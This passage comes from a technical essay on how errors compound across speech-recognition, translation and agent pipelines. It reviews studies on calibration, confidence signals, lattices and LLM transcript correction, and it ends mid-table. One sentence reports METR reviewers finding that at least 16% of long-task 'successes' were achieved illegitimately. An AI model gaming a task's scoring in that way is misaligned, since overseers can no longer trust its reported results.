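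The mathematics is right, so the dispute is over the assumptions. One reply is that $e$ varies between models, and if better models keep reducing it, the length of task at which they fail can grow very fast. Another is that agents notice and repair mistakes, which changes the shape of the curve as well as its steepness. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of knocking an agent off course, and each step after that has a 20% chance of bringing it back. The chance that it is on course at a given moment then settles at about 91% ($0.20/0.22$), however long the task is. Errors that can't be undone still cause an exponential decline, but its rate depends only on how often those errors occur. If they occur in one step in a thousand, an agent has a 95% chance of avoiding them for 50 steps and a 37% chance for 1,000.

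Current models complete tasks too long for LeCun's pessimistic conclusion to hold in practice. On the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six without writing out its reasoning, while GPT-5, which reasons first, managed 2,176. If GPT-5 never corrected itself, its error rate would be about one in 10,000 additions.

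The main evidence from more realistic work is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), a summary of METR's results, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours and reports that time horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023. As of October 2026, several newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had no published time horizon.

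Scores on the longest tasks also overstate success somewhat. METR's reviewers judged that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks over eight hours had succeeded illegitimately, according to Metavert. Even so, a model with a fixed error rate and a short limit would not produce this trend.

These results don't show which reply to LeCun is right, because a longer time horizon could come from fewer mistakes or from better repair. Under the product rule, doubling the horizon means halving the error rate. Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld runs show repair more directly, since the planner shows when an agent has gone wrong and when it has recovered the lost progress. The last row follows from their overall success rates.

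| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 201 of 512 | 258 of 416 |
| Average position of the first error | 35% of the way through | 20% of the way through |
| Runs with an error in which the remaining plan returned to its earlier length | 60% | 63% |
| Runs with an error that still succeeded | 10% | 8% |
| Runs without an error that succeeded | 78% | 71% |

The agents usually recovered from their first error but seldom completed the task. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps agents used to undo the damage. That is probably only part of the explanation, because runs with early errors did especially badly, succeeding 3% and 6% of the time, even though an early error leaves more steps for recovery. Harder games may well cause both early errors and failed recoveries. The models were also small, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a frontier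 agent repairs its mistakes.

### Why a misheard request is harder to repair

When a tool call fails, the agent usually gets an error message. It still has the caller's request, so it can correct the call, try again, and compare the result with the request. The agents in ALFWorld sometimes took the wrong step, but they too had the right goal to return to.

If the recognizer writes "dos" (two) for "doce" (twelve), the agent starts with the wrong goal. It cancels room two, and the booking system confirms the cancellation. If the agent carefully checks the confirmation against the transcribed request, it will find that they match. A more capable agent could check more reliably and still reach the same wrong conclusion, because it is checking against the faulty text.

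The agent can discover the mistake only if something conflicts with that text, such as the failed search for the misheard email address. Another guest's name on the booking for room two would also reveal a conflict, if the agent looked at the name before cancelling. Otherwise, the information needed to discover the mistake has to come from the caller or the original audio.

The benchmarks that support the optimistic view of long tasks mostly give agents their instructions as clean text, so they don't test this kind of error. Better repair raises the success rate of the agent's own steps, but the agent can't repair recognition and translation mistakes unless something exposes them. In the three-stage example, replacing the 95% agent with a perfect one would raise the pipeline's success rate from 79% to only 83%, because the recognizer, the translator or both would still be wrong in the other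 17% of cases.

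## Which warning signs survive a handoff?

On a noisy phone line, the hotel's speech recognizer might get the room number wrong and write "Cancele la la habitación dos eh". A careful reader would take the repeated word and the stray "eh" as signs of a bad line. But a good translator will probably write "Cancel room two", a fluent sentence that keeps the wrong number and removes both signs.

Translators and language models learn mostly from well-formed text, so they tend to produce well-formed text whatever they receive. Readers usually want that, but it means an agent can't judge the quality of the original input from how well-formed the text it gets is.

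### How rewriting hides errors

Repeated translation can introduce errors that leave no visible sign in the text. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small language models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news item began by reporting that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. Llama 3.1 8B translated it through Thai. In the version after ten rounds, a bus was fined, and in the version after 100, a small car was compensated for a collision with a rock. Each version is readable English, so someone who saw only the last one would have no reason to suspect that the story had involved a lorry.

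Translating news articles through Thai reduced their factual accuracy four to five times as fast as translating them through French. A real pipeline usually translates once in each direction, and the lorry story was still mostly right after two rounds. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what such errors look like than of how many to expect.

Larger models also lose content when they rewrite. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields. They asked for an edit, such as splitting a ledger by expense category, and then gave a second instruction to reverse it. After one such pair of edits, the best three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) scored between 94% and 97% for similarity to the original. After ten pairs, they scored between 72% and 81%.

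GPT 5.4 did less damage than the product rule predicts. If every pair had preserved 94.3% of the document, as its first pair did, 56% would have remained after ten pairs, but it scored 71.5%. The damage was still hard to notice, because it consisted of a few severe errors in otherwise normal documents. Laban and colleagues measured it with a separate scoring program for each field. When they asked GPT 5.4 to compare the documents instead, its judgments accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in those scores. Detecting damage is even harder for a later stage in a pipeline, which has only the new version.

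*The Hallucination Snowball* measures how error detection changes along a chain of researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer agents. The experiment planted 346 wrong numbers among the figures the researcher took from companies' financial filings, across 140 questions, shifting dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two detectors then checked each agent's output. GPT-4o had no source documents and could only look for suspicious claims, while a program compared the numbers with the correct ones.

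| Output checked | GPT-4o | Number-matching program | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The paper describes a wrong number passing through four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible. If the researcher overstates a company's costs, the analyst may calculate an 8.3% rise from them, and the writer may blame the rise on supply problems. A reader can look up the raw figure, but checking the 8.3% requires finding both years' costs and redoing the calculation.

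Detection probably fell partly because later agents left out some of the planted numbers. In a similar pipeline with no checks, only 60.7% of the planted numbers were still in the final report, so some of the 23.7% that neither detector found at the end may have been absent rather than overlooked.

The paper also reports the chance that a planted number escapes detection at each handoff, which rises from 24.6% to 48.3% to 89.3%. These figures come from another version of the pipeline, in which a program checked the numbers at every handoff and reported any errors to the next agent. They are shares of all 346 planted numbers, including those that had already disappeared. The last column below instead divides by the numbers still present, assuming that the program flagged only those.

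| Handoff | Published chance of escape | Planted numbers still present | Chance of escape if present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | 24.6% | 96.8% | 22% |
| Analyst to writer | 48.3% | 70.2% | 26% |
| Writer to reviewer | 89.3% | 24.6% | 57% |

Errors seem harder to catch once they are part of a narrative, but by much less than the published figures suggest. Multiplying those figures gives a 10.6% chance that an error escapes all three checks, but 23.1% of the planted numbers escaped, mainly because the later checks mostly caught numbers that the first had already caught.

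The hotel's error would be hard to detect even before any rewriting, because room two is as plausible as room twelve. In a separate test on the researcher's output, the best model, Qwen3.5-397B, found 98% of the wrong percentages but only 86% of the wrong dollar amounts, which were more often plausible.

### What each signal measures

If the text looks normal, the pipeline needs some other sign that the text may be wrong. The table shows what six common signals would probably indicate after the hotel's recognizer writes "dos" for "doce".

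| Signal | What it uses | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizer word score | Audio and competing transcripts | Low, if "doce" was a close competitor |
| Translation quality estimate | Transcript and translation | High |
| Token probability | The translator's probabilities for its own words | High |
| Agreement among samples | Several translations of one transcript | All of them mean room two |
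| Stated confidence | The text that the agent has received | High |
| Back-translation | Translation and transcript | Exact match |

Only the recognizer's score uses the audio. The other five start from a transcript that is already wrong, so their favourable results are correct only relative to that transcript.

A translator can therefore be perfectly calibrated and still give no warning. Suppose it is right 99% of the time when it is 99% confident, and that the recognizer gives "dos" a probability of 0.40, as in the earlier example. The chance that the caller said "dos" and that the translator handled it correctly is

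$$P(\text{transcript right}) \times P(\text{translation right} \mid \text{transcript right}) = 0.40 \times 0.99 \approx 0.40$$

The translator outputs only the 0.99. An engineer who tested it on thousands of written sentences would find nothing wrong with its confidence, because the 0.40 comes from a different stage.

### Recognizer scores and translation errors

A recognizer can score a word by adding up the probabilities of all the candidate transcripts that contain it at that point:

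$$P(w \mid X) = \sum_{S\,:\,w \in S} P(S \mid X)$$

In the hotel example, this gives "doce" a score of 0.60 and "dos" 0.40, even though the single most probable transcript contains "dos". An agent that received these scores would have good reason to doubt the room number.

The recognizer's score is a useful warning only if the right word was among the candidates it scored. If the caller's "doce" sounds exactly like "dos", the recognizer can give "dos" a high score and be wrong. The score also doesn't reflect mistakes the translator makes later.

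Le, Lecouteux and Besacier (2016), in *Automatic Quality Assessment for Speech Translation Using Joint ASR and MT Features*, measured how well such scores predict errors in the final translation. They used 6,693 recordings of French sentences, two speech recognizers and a phrase-based translator into English. To carry the recognizer's information across the handoff, they aligned each English word with the French words it came from. They averaged the scores when an English word had several French sources, and copied the previous English word's scores when it had none.

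They then tried to label each English word good or bad, using a human-corrected translation as the standard. The table gives the average of two F-measures, one for good words and one for bad. An F-measure combines how often a label is right when it is used with the share of words that should have the label and receive it.

| Information used | Recognizer with 17.4% WER | Recognizer with 12.5% WER |
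|---|---|---|
| Recognition only | 49.7% | 44.6% |
| Translation only | 60.6% | 59.8% |
| Both, in one classifier | 60.3% | 59.2% |

Recognizer information alone did no better at this setting than tossing a coin for each word, which would score about 49%. Part of the reason is that the translator made mistakes of its own. Even with correct transcripts, 18% of its words were bad, compared with 39% with the weaker recognizer's transcripts.

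The recognizer's information became useful when Le and colleagues required more confidence before calling a word good. At one such threshold, adding it to the translation information left the F-measure for identifying bad words at 60% but raised the F-measure for good words from 61% to 68%, so the combination would cause fewer false alarms.

The result shows that an engineer shouldn't assume a low recognizer score means a bad translation, or a high score a good one. But the translator is obsolete and the result is an average over every word, so it doesn't show how well a current recognizer's score would identify a misheard room number.

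### Checks that start from the transcript

Translation quality estimation predicts how good a translation is without a reference translation. A typical estimator is a neural network that scores the translation against the source text, and it can detect an omission or a mistranslated word. For speech, the source text is usually a recognizer's transcript, so the estimator may compare a wrong translation with an equally wrong source.

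In an example from *SpeechQE* (Han, Duh and Carpuat, 2024), a Spanish speaker said "campeonato" (championship), the recognizer wrote "campamento" (camp), and the English translation also had "camp". A quality estimator gave the translation 0.93. A metric that had the correct transcript and a reference translation gave it 0.61. An estimator that Han and colleagues trained to use the audio gave it 0.50 and marked "camp" as a major error.

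In this example, one Whisper model translated the speech directly, without using that transcript, which a smaller Whisper model wrote for the estimator. Both models confused the same two words, so the estimator's check wasn't independent. Cettolo and colleagues warn of a similar bias when the recognizer used for scoring shares components or training data with the system under test.

Across 4,160 English–German translations of scientific talks, the best estimator's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.58 when it received correct transcripts and at 0.49 when it received a recognizer's transcripts. The audio-based estimator reached 0.51, just above the best transcript-based one at 0.50, and was slightly worse than a good recognizer and text model at finding which words were wrong. Access to the audio clearly helped with "campeonato", but the average improvement was small.

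Token probabilities come from the translator itself. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns each one a probability given the source and the text so far. The log-probability of the whole translation is the sum

$$\log P(T \mid S) = \sum_{i} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}, S)$$

A low value can mean that the source was difficult for the translator, or merely that the sentence is long, since every token lowers the sum. Dividing by the number of tokens reduces the effect of length but, as Lin and colleagues note, doesn't remove it. A translator may also divide its probability among several good wordings, which makes each look doubtful.

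Semantic entropy deals with different wordings by grouping sampled outputs that mean the same thing. If a fraction $p_c$ of the samples has meaning $c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose a translator produces ten translations of the transcript "Cancele la habitación dos", six reading "Cancel room two" and four "Please cancel room 2". The entropy is about 0.67 when counted by wording but zero when counted by meaning, because every sample refers to room two. A speech LLM that sampled ten translations from the audio might instead produce six for room twelve and four for room two. The entropy by meaning would then be 0.67, a useful warning. Entropy by meaning can therefore reveal the error when the samples start from the audio but miss it when they start from the transcript.

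Grouping is also harder for actions than for sentences. Lin and colleagues point out that whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences in the task. Calls to cancel room 2 and room 12 differ by one character but affect different guests. Two searches with different wording might retrieve the same booking.

Agreement among agents has a similar weakness. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how small inaccuracies can become a false consensus as agents reuse each other's messages. If three agents read the same faulty transcript and all choose room two, their three answers amount to one piece of evidence.

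Back-translation converts the translation back into the source language so that a program or a person can compare the result with the original. It can reveal a lost negation or a changed date. But "Cancel room two" translates back to "Cancele la habitación dos", which matches the faulty transcript exactly. Back-translation can catch the hotel's error only if someone compares the result with what the caller said.

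Back-translation can miss translation errors too. In one of Le and colleagues' examples, the translator left the French verb "chauffe" (heats up) untranslated in an English sentence about brains. Translating the sentence back into French would probably leave "chauffe" in place, and the French would look fine.

### Asking the model how sure it is

An engineer can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number. This works even with a model that doesn't reveal its token probabilities. The model can consider everything in its context, but if that context contains "Cancel room two" and no sign of "doce", it has no way to infer that the recognizer was unsure. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, describes the same problem between agents, where one agent may treat another's uncertain output as fact.

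Asking a model about its claim in a separate conversation can help catch errors of general knowledge. Zhang, Press and colleagues found in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that models often give a wrong answer and then make further false claims to explain it. When questioned separately, GPT-3.5 recognized 67% of its false claims as wrong, GPT-4 recognized 87%, and Llama 2 70B recognized 94%. A caller's room number isn't general knowledge, so a fresh conversation would do little to help the hotel catch a wrong one.

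A method that is well calibrated over many requests may not help with a single one. The survey reports that such methods often struggle to separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which an agent needs to do when choosing between "two" and "twelve".

### Stated confidence over 50 steps

Lin and colleagues tested whether agents' stated confidence becomes more useful as a task progresses. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 300 questions from HotpotQA by searching documents, with at most six steps per question. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B did the ALFWorld household tasks, with up to 50 steps. At every step, each agent stated its confidence in its next action and the probability that it would complete the whole task.

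To measure calibration, the researchers sorted these forecasts into ten bins by size and compared the forecasts in each bin with the actual outcomes:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{success rate}_m - \text{average forecast}_m\,\bigr|$$

where $n_m$ of the $n$ forecasts fall in bin $m$. They also calculated a signed gap, the average forecast minus the success rate, separately for early and late steps. A positive gap means overconfidence.

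| Model and task | Calibration error, all steps | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | −10 points | +29 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 0.248 | +25 points | +61 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | −12 points | +42 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | +30 points | +83 points |

All four models were overconfident late in the task, although Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 forecasts. Runs that succeed tend to finish early, so those still going near the step limit mostly fail. The agents evidently didn't lower their forecasts enough to reflect this.

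Averaging over all steps can hide large gaps at the late ones. Qwen2.5-32B's gap rose from −17 points at the first step to +32 at the sixth. When the researchers adjusted all its forecasts with a single correction curve, the overall calibration error fell from 0.125 to 0.028, but the late gaps hardly changed. A monitor based on the overall figure would therefore be most misleading at the point where the agent's runs were most likely to fail.

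The researchers also compared stated confidence with a simple statistical model that predicted success from the step number alone. On ALFWorld, the step number was much better at ranking successful runs above failed ones. Its AUROC was 0.76 against 0.53 for Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts, and 0.77 against 0.29 for Llama's, which were worse than guessing. On HotpotQA, Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than the step number did but were much less well calibrated. Qwen2.5-32B's AUROC was 0.59 against 0.56 for the step number, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

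The researchers fitted the step-number model to actual outcomes, an advantage the agents did not have. Recalibrating Llama's forecasts with the same kind of data removed almost all their calibration error, but only by moving nearly every forecast to about 11%, the average success rate across all steps. The AUROC was then 0.50, so the recalibrated forecasts were no better than chance at spotting failures.

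Confidence in individual actions gave little warning either. At their first wrong step on ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's stated confidence in its action averaged 86% and Llama's averaged 84%. Llama's average over all steps was probably about the same, since it took the right kind of step about 96% of the time and its stated confidence was 11 to 13 points lower than that.

The long tasks used fairly small models, so the figures may not apply to the best current agents. Every agent also received its goal as clean text. The hotel's agent could cancel room two within a step or two. At that point, the low step number would be read as a sign that all is well, and the agent would have met no difficulty that might lower its confidence.

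### Deliberate errors

Calibration describes how often a system is right on a particular mix of inputs. If a recognizer is right on 99% of the ordinary calls that it scores at 0.99, it is confidently wrong on the other 1%. Someone who finds an input in that 1% can send it repeatedly, and the recognizer will be wrong every time with the same high confidence. An attacker can also craft speech, images or text to cause a confident mistake, including inputs unlike any in the calibration test.

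Some attacks don't require the model to make a mistake. If a caller clearly asks to cancel somebody else's booking, the recognizer and translator will both be right to report high confidence, because their scores measure how likely the words are to be correct, not whether the caller is honest or has permission. Low uncertainty doesn't prove that an action is safe, so the booking system still has to check whose booking it is.

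## Does passing several readings work better than passing one?

A low score can show the hotel's agent that "dos" is doubtful, but not what else the caller might have said. Suppose that on another call the recognizer gives "dos" a probability of 0.55 and "doce" 0.45, and passes on both. The booking records show that this caller has reserved room 12 and not room 2, so before considering the audio, the agent puts the chance that the caller wants to cancel room 12 at 0.90 and room 2 at 0.02. The other 0.08 covers rooms whose numbers sound like neither word.

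Bayes' rule combines the two sources by multiplying them for each room and dividing by the total:

$$P(\text{room 12} \mid \text{audio, records}) = \frac{0.45 \times 0.90}{0.45 \times 0.90 + 0.55 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.405}{0.416} \approx 0.97$$

The recognizer scored the wrong room slightly higher, but with the records the agent can assign a probability of about 97% to the right one. If it had received only "dos" and the score of 0.55, it would have had good reason to ask which room the caller meant. It could not have calculated the 97%, because it would have had no information about which words shared the other 0.45. It might have guessed room 12 from the records alone, but without any evidence that "doce" fitted the sound.

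Strictly, Bayes' rule uses the probability of the audio given each word. The recognizer's scores can substitute for this only if the recognizer's prior probabilities for the two words were equal. If its training had made "dos" twice as likely as "doce", correcting for that would raise the answer to almost 99%.

Recognizer scores are also often unreliable. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) found that the scores of right and wrong words overlap so much that any cutoff misses most errors or raises many false alarms. In the hotel example, a poor score matters little because the records strongly favor room 12. If the correct score for "doce" were 0.10 instead of 0.45, the probability of room 12 would still be 83%. But if the caller had reserved both rooms and was equally likely to cancel either, the records wouldn't help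 the agent choose between them, and it would have to ask.

### Lists, lattices and confusion networks

A recognizer can pass along alternative transcripts in three common formats. The drawing shows the same three transcripts in each. "Cancelé", with the stress on the last syllable, means "I cancelled".

```
N-best list
  1. cancele la habitación dos    0.48
  2. cancele la habitación doce   0.45
  3. cancelé la habitación dos    0.07

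Lattice
       ┌─ cancele 0.93 ─ la ─ habitación ─┬─ dos  0.52 ─┐
start ─┤                                  └─ doce 0.48 ─┼─ end
       └─ cancelé 0.07 ─ la ─ habitación ─── dos  1.00 ─┘

Confusion network
  cancele 0.93 │ la 1.00 │ habitación 1.00 │ dos  0.55
  cancelé 0.07 │         │                 │ doce 0.45
```

An n-best list contains each transcript in full, so it is easy to read but repeats the words that the transcripts share. A later stage that processes each entry separately has to run $n$ times. For example, scoring each transcript with a large language model adds delay and takes up memory. *Cached LLM Probability Retrieval for Speech Recognition* (2026) therefore proposes computing many of the probabilities in advance and looking them up.

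A lattice stores each shared stretch of words once. Each score is the probability of a word given the path so far, so multiplying along a path gives the probability of the transcript ($0.93 \times 0.52 \approx 0.48$). A confusion network puts competing words in columns and gives each word its total score across the transcripts, which is the score the Bayes calculation used. The network doesn't record which words occurred together, so it also allows "cancelé la habitación doce", which isn't on the list.

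Compact formats such as confusion networks matter most when several words are uncertain. If a request has ten words with two candidates each, a list of every combination has 1,024 entries, while a confusion network needs only 20 words.

### Translating a whole lattice

In *Neural Lattice-to-Sequence Models for Uncertain Inputs*, Sperber, Neubig and colleagues (2017) built a neural translator that reads a lattice instead of a sentence. They trained it on Fisher, a set of about 139,000 sentences from Spanish phone calls between strangers, and also tested it on Callhome, a smaller set of calls between relatives and friends. In *Lattice Transformer for Speech Translation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) adapted the transformer, the newer kind of network that language models also use, to read lattices.

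The table gives BLEU scores for translators that received the same kind of input in their final training as in the test.

| Translator and test set | Best transcript | Lattice without scores | Lattice with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Fisher | 36.6 | 36.1 | 38.0 |
| 2017, Callhome | 13.3 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| 2019, Fisher | 38.5 | 37.9 | 39.2 |
| 2019, Callhome | 14.5 | 14.2 | 14.9 |

Lattices with scores beat the best transcript in every row, by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Without the scores, lattices did worse than the best transcript in three of the four rows. Alternatives are evidently of little use to a translator without scores to indicate which are likely.

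The scores did the most good in the translator's attention, which decides how much each input word influences the next output word. Sperber and colleagues set the weight of input word $i$ in proportion to

$$w_i^{S} \, e^{s_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the recognizer's score for the word, $s_i$ is the translator's own estimate of its relevance, and $S$ controls how much the recognizer's score counts. Training settled on $S = 0.62$. If the translator considered "dos" and "doce" equally relevant, their scores of 0.55 and 0.45 would give "dos" only 13% more weight. With scores of 0.95 and 0.05 it would get about six times as much. When the researchers removed the scores from attention and kept them elsewhere, BLEU on Fisher fell from 38.0 to 36.3.

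The lattices contained much more useful information than the translators extracted. On Fisher, the recognizer's best transcripts had a WER of 36.5%, while the most accurate path through each lattice had a WER of 16.1%. The 2017 translator trained on best transcripts scored 44.6 when given the most accurate paths. Always choosing the most accurate path would have gained 8 points, whereas the lattice translator gained 1.4.

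### Did lattices help more on worse audio?

Sperber and colleagues sorted their test sentences by word error rate and found that lattices helped except where the best transcript was already very good. The recognizer's scores helped most at moderate error rates and not at all at very high ones. The researchers suspect that the scores become less reliable when the recognizer makes many errors. If so, the scores would be least useful to the hotel's agent on the worst phone lines.

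The smaller gains on Callhome, where about 65% of words were wrong, are consistent with this but don't prove it. Callhome also had much less training data, and its BLEU scores use one reference translation instead of four.

### Why most systems still passed one transcript

Zhang and colleagues noted in 2019 that most neural speech translation systems still used only the best transcript. One reason was that the recurrent networks that replaced older phrase-based translators could not use the same efficient method to search a lattice. Lattices also differ in shape from sentence to sentence, which makes them hard to process in batches. The 2017 program trained about 75 times as fast on ordinary sentences as on lattices, although translating a lattice took only 1.2 times as long as translating an ordinary sentence. The 2019 version took about twice as long as an ordinary transformer to train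 and 40% longer to run.

The gains were probably too small to justify using lattices. With only the best transcript as input, moving from the 2017 network to the transformer raised the Fisher score by 1.9 points, more than the lattice had added to the older network. As recognizers improved, more of the input also fell into the range where lattices don't help.

Giving lattices to an existing translator didn't work well either. When the 2017 translator was trained on best transcripts and then given lattices, it scored only 25.8 on Fisher, and many of its translations were too long.

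### Five transcripts at once

An n-best list doesn't need a special network. *When End-to-End is Overkill* fed five English transcripts into an ordinary translator and averaged the results inside the network as it wrote each Chinese word. According to the paper's table, the recognizer's first choice produced the best of the five translations 45.35% of the time, the second choice 16.7%, and even the fifth 11.7%. The paper's prose instead ties the 45.35%, mentioned earlier, to the transcript with the lowest WER.

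Translating the recognizer's most accurate candidate transcript instead of its first choice raised the BLEU score from 32.9 to 36.0. In practice, choosing by accuracy could gain at most these 3.1 points, because identifying the most accurate candidate requires the correct transcript.

In the main experiment, the ordinary cascade scored 36.8 and simple averaging over five transcripts scored 36.9. Averaging did better once a program had lined up the matching words, and the paper reports 37.3 for its model after one pass through the training data. The gain may be small partly because the method gives all five transcripts equal weight and ignores the recognizer's scores. Longer lists would not help much, since the first transcript contained 92.0% of the words the speaker used, five together contained 94.3%, and twenty contained 95.5%.

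Another option is to pass on several translations. *GenTranslate* (2024) trained a language model to merge a translator's five best outputs into one. On FLEURS, with 15 languages translated into English, this raised a cascade's average from 31.9 to 34.0 BLEU and a direct model's from 27.1 to 30.1. The direct model's larger gain may reflect its lower starting score, but its candidates also came straight from the audio, so unlike several translations of one transcript, they could reflect different interpretations of what the speaker had said.

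In *Blending LLMs into Cascaded Speech Translation* (2024), a language model uses the recognizer's n-best list to write a single transcript, and the translator receives only that transcript.

### What a language model does with one transcript

A language model that corrects a single transcript has to guess which words are wrong, and it can easily replace a correct word with a more familiar one. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribe three sets of recordings and then correct its own drafts. It introduced errors into 13% to 32% of the error-free drafts when it worked without the audio, compared with 1% to 3% when it had the audio. The instructions also differed, so the audio may not account for the whole difference. A second model, Voxtral, rarely changed anything without the audio and didn't show the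 same pattern.

In medical dictation, Gemini made fluent errors, such as changing "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". When another recognizer misspelled oxiconazole, an antifungal drug, as "oxyconosol", Gemini, working without the audio, changed it to "oxycontin", an opioid. This also removed the misspelling, which could have served as a warning. With the audio, Gemini wrote the right drug.

Confidence scores can indicate which words in a transcript may need correcting. In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to correct transcripts of people with dysarthria, a motor disorder that affects articulation. One version received only the words. The other also received a confidence score after each word, as in "HOW[1.00] MANY[0.85] RAFELLES[0.61]", which should read "how many refills". The table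 shows word error rate (WER).

| Test recordings | Uncorrected | Corrected from words alone | Corrected with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that many speakers read | 15.6% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Individual commands and spontaneous speech | 9.9% | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| A different collection, TORGO | 10.8% | 20.0% | 10.6% |

The scores mainly kept correction from adding errors. On TORGO, correction without the scores nearly doubled the error rate, while correction with them left it almost unchanged. On the sentences that many speakers read, the scores made the result slightly worse, probably because the model had seen many of the same sentences in training and could recognize them from the words alone.

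In one example, the recognizer correctly wrote "teased" with a score of 0.99. The model with scores kept "teased", but the model without scores changed it to "asked", whose forms appear 424 times in the training data, compared with 7 for "tease".

These results also depend on how the engineer turns the recognizer's probabilities into scores. The 10.6% for TORGO comes from the best of twelve settings, and the worst gave 12.6%, which is higher than the WER without correction. With Whisper's transcripts of the same recordings, the WER was 8.6% before correction and between 8.5% and 15.4% after it.

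### What a language model does with several transcripts

Scores can show that a word is doubtful, but the corrector still has to think of the replacement. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, tested whether it helps to supply the alternatives as well. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2, for three tasks and measured the WER on 2,647 recordings:

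| Task | WER |
|---|---|
| No correction | 13.63% |
| Edit the top transcript, without seeing the others | 13.33% |
| Choose one of five transcripts, without editing | 13.25% |
| Read all five and edit | 11.78% |

Most of the benefit required both the alternative transcripts and the freedom to edit. It also required training. An untrained version that read all five transcripts had a word error rate of 13.66%, no better than using the top transcript unchanged.

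This experiment also comes close to measuring the effect on a tool call. Zheng and colleagues used other models to extract each speaker's intent and the details of the request, such as a date or place, and scored the results against what the same models extracted from the correct transcript. On recordings whose top transcript contained an error, the trained corrector raised accuracy on intent from 82.5% to 85.5% and the F-measure on details from 52.2% to 57.9%. The details improved more but remained much less reliable, which is a problem for an agent that needs a detail such as a room number.

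Larger models can do more without extra training. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 five transcripts of each sentence in West Frisian, a language with about 400,000 speakers. When the model had to choose one, the word error rate (WER) fell from 13.5% to 12.1%. When it could write its own version, after seeing three worked examples, the WER fell to 8.9%, lower than the 9.6% it would have reached by always choosing the most accurate transcript. The improvement was larger on sentences that had never been online, so the model had not simply memorized the test.

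GPT-5.1 can improve on the listed readings because it has learned how Frisian sentences usually go. That would not help with a room number, and a model that is free to rewrite can also add errors. On the first set of recordings, GPT-5.1 fixed 1,751 errors and introduced 422, about one for every four it fixed. Requiring it to choose between "dos" and "doce" would prevent it from introducing a third room number, though it could still choose the wrong one.

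Qwen3-8B had the opposite problem of rarely changing the recognizer's first choice. Even after training on Frisian transcripts, it kept that choice 97.3% of the time when it was free to rewrite and 99.8% of the time when it had to choose from the list. Passing on five readings can therefore produce almost the same output as passing on one.

### Alternatives inside a prompt

A confusion network can also go into a prompt as ordinary text, with a bar between alternatives. *Towards ASR Robust Spoken Language Understanding Through In-Context Learning* (Everson, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 4,800 spoken questions about written passages. In one case, the recognizer turned "When was his article published" into "one was his article published", and the model answered with the article's title. With "one|when" in the prompt instead, it gave the correct year.

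On average, passing a confusion network instead of the best transcript helped only slightly. Without a worked example in the prompt, GPT-3.5 gave exactly the right answer to 36.5% of questions from the best transcript, but at most 35.3% from a confusion network. With one worked example, the figures were 43.0% and 44.7%. A smaller model, BLOOMZ-3B, did better with the best transcript, with or without the example. GPT-3.5 also did better with the best transcript when more than about 70% of a question's words were wrong, much as lattice scores stopped helping on very bad audio.

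Extra readings sometimes introduced errors into a good transcript. For example, the recognizer correctly transcribed "What do these teachers not do?", but the network replaced "not" with "knocked" and "knock", and GPT-3.5 answered "knock".

The best results came from dropping every word with a probability below 0.3. This cutoff would keep "doce" at 0.45 but remove it at 0.20, even though the booking records would still make room 12 about 92% likely. A cutoff that works well on average can therefore remove a word that other evidence supports. The prompt also leaves out the scores of the words it keeps, so a model given "dos|doce" can't do the calculation in the hotel example.

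### Combining several readings with records

*RECOVER* (Kumar and Sachdeva, 2026) is closer to the hotel example because it combines several transcripts with a list of known names. It runs Whisper five times with different amounts of randomness, and GPT-4o picks the best transcript and proposes corrections. Each correction must come from the list and resemble the original word, and a second call to the language model must approve it. The table shows the WER for words in names and specialist terms, with one transcript and with five.

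| Recordings | Uncorrected | List and one transcript | List and five transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
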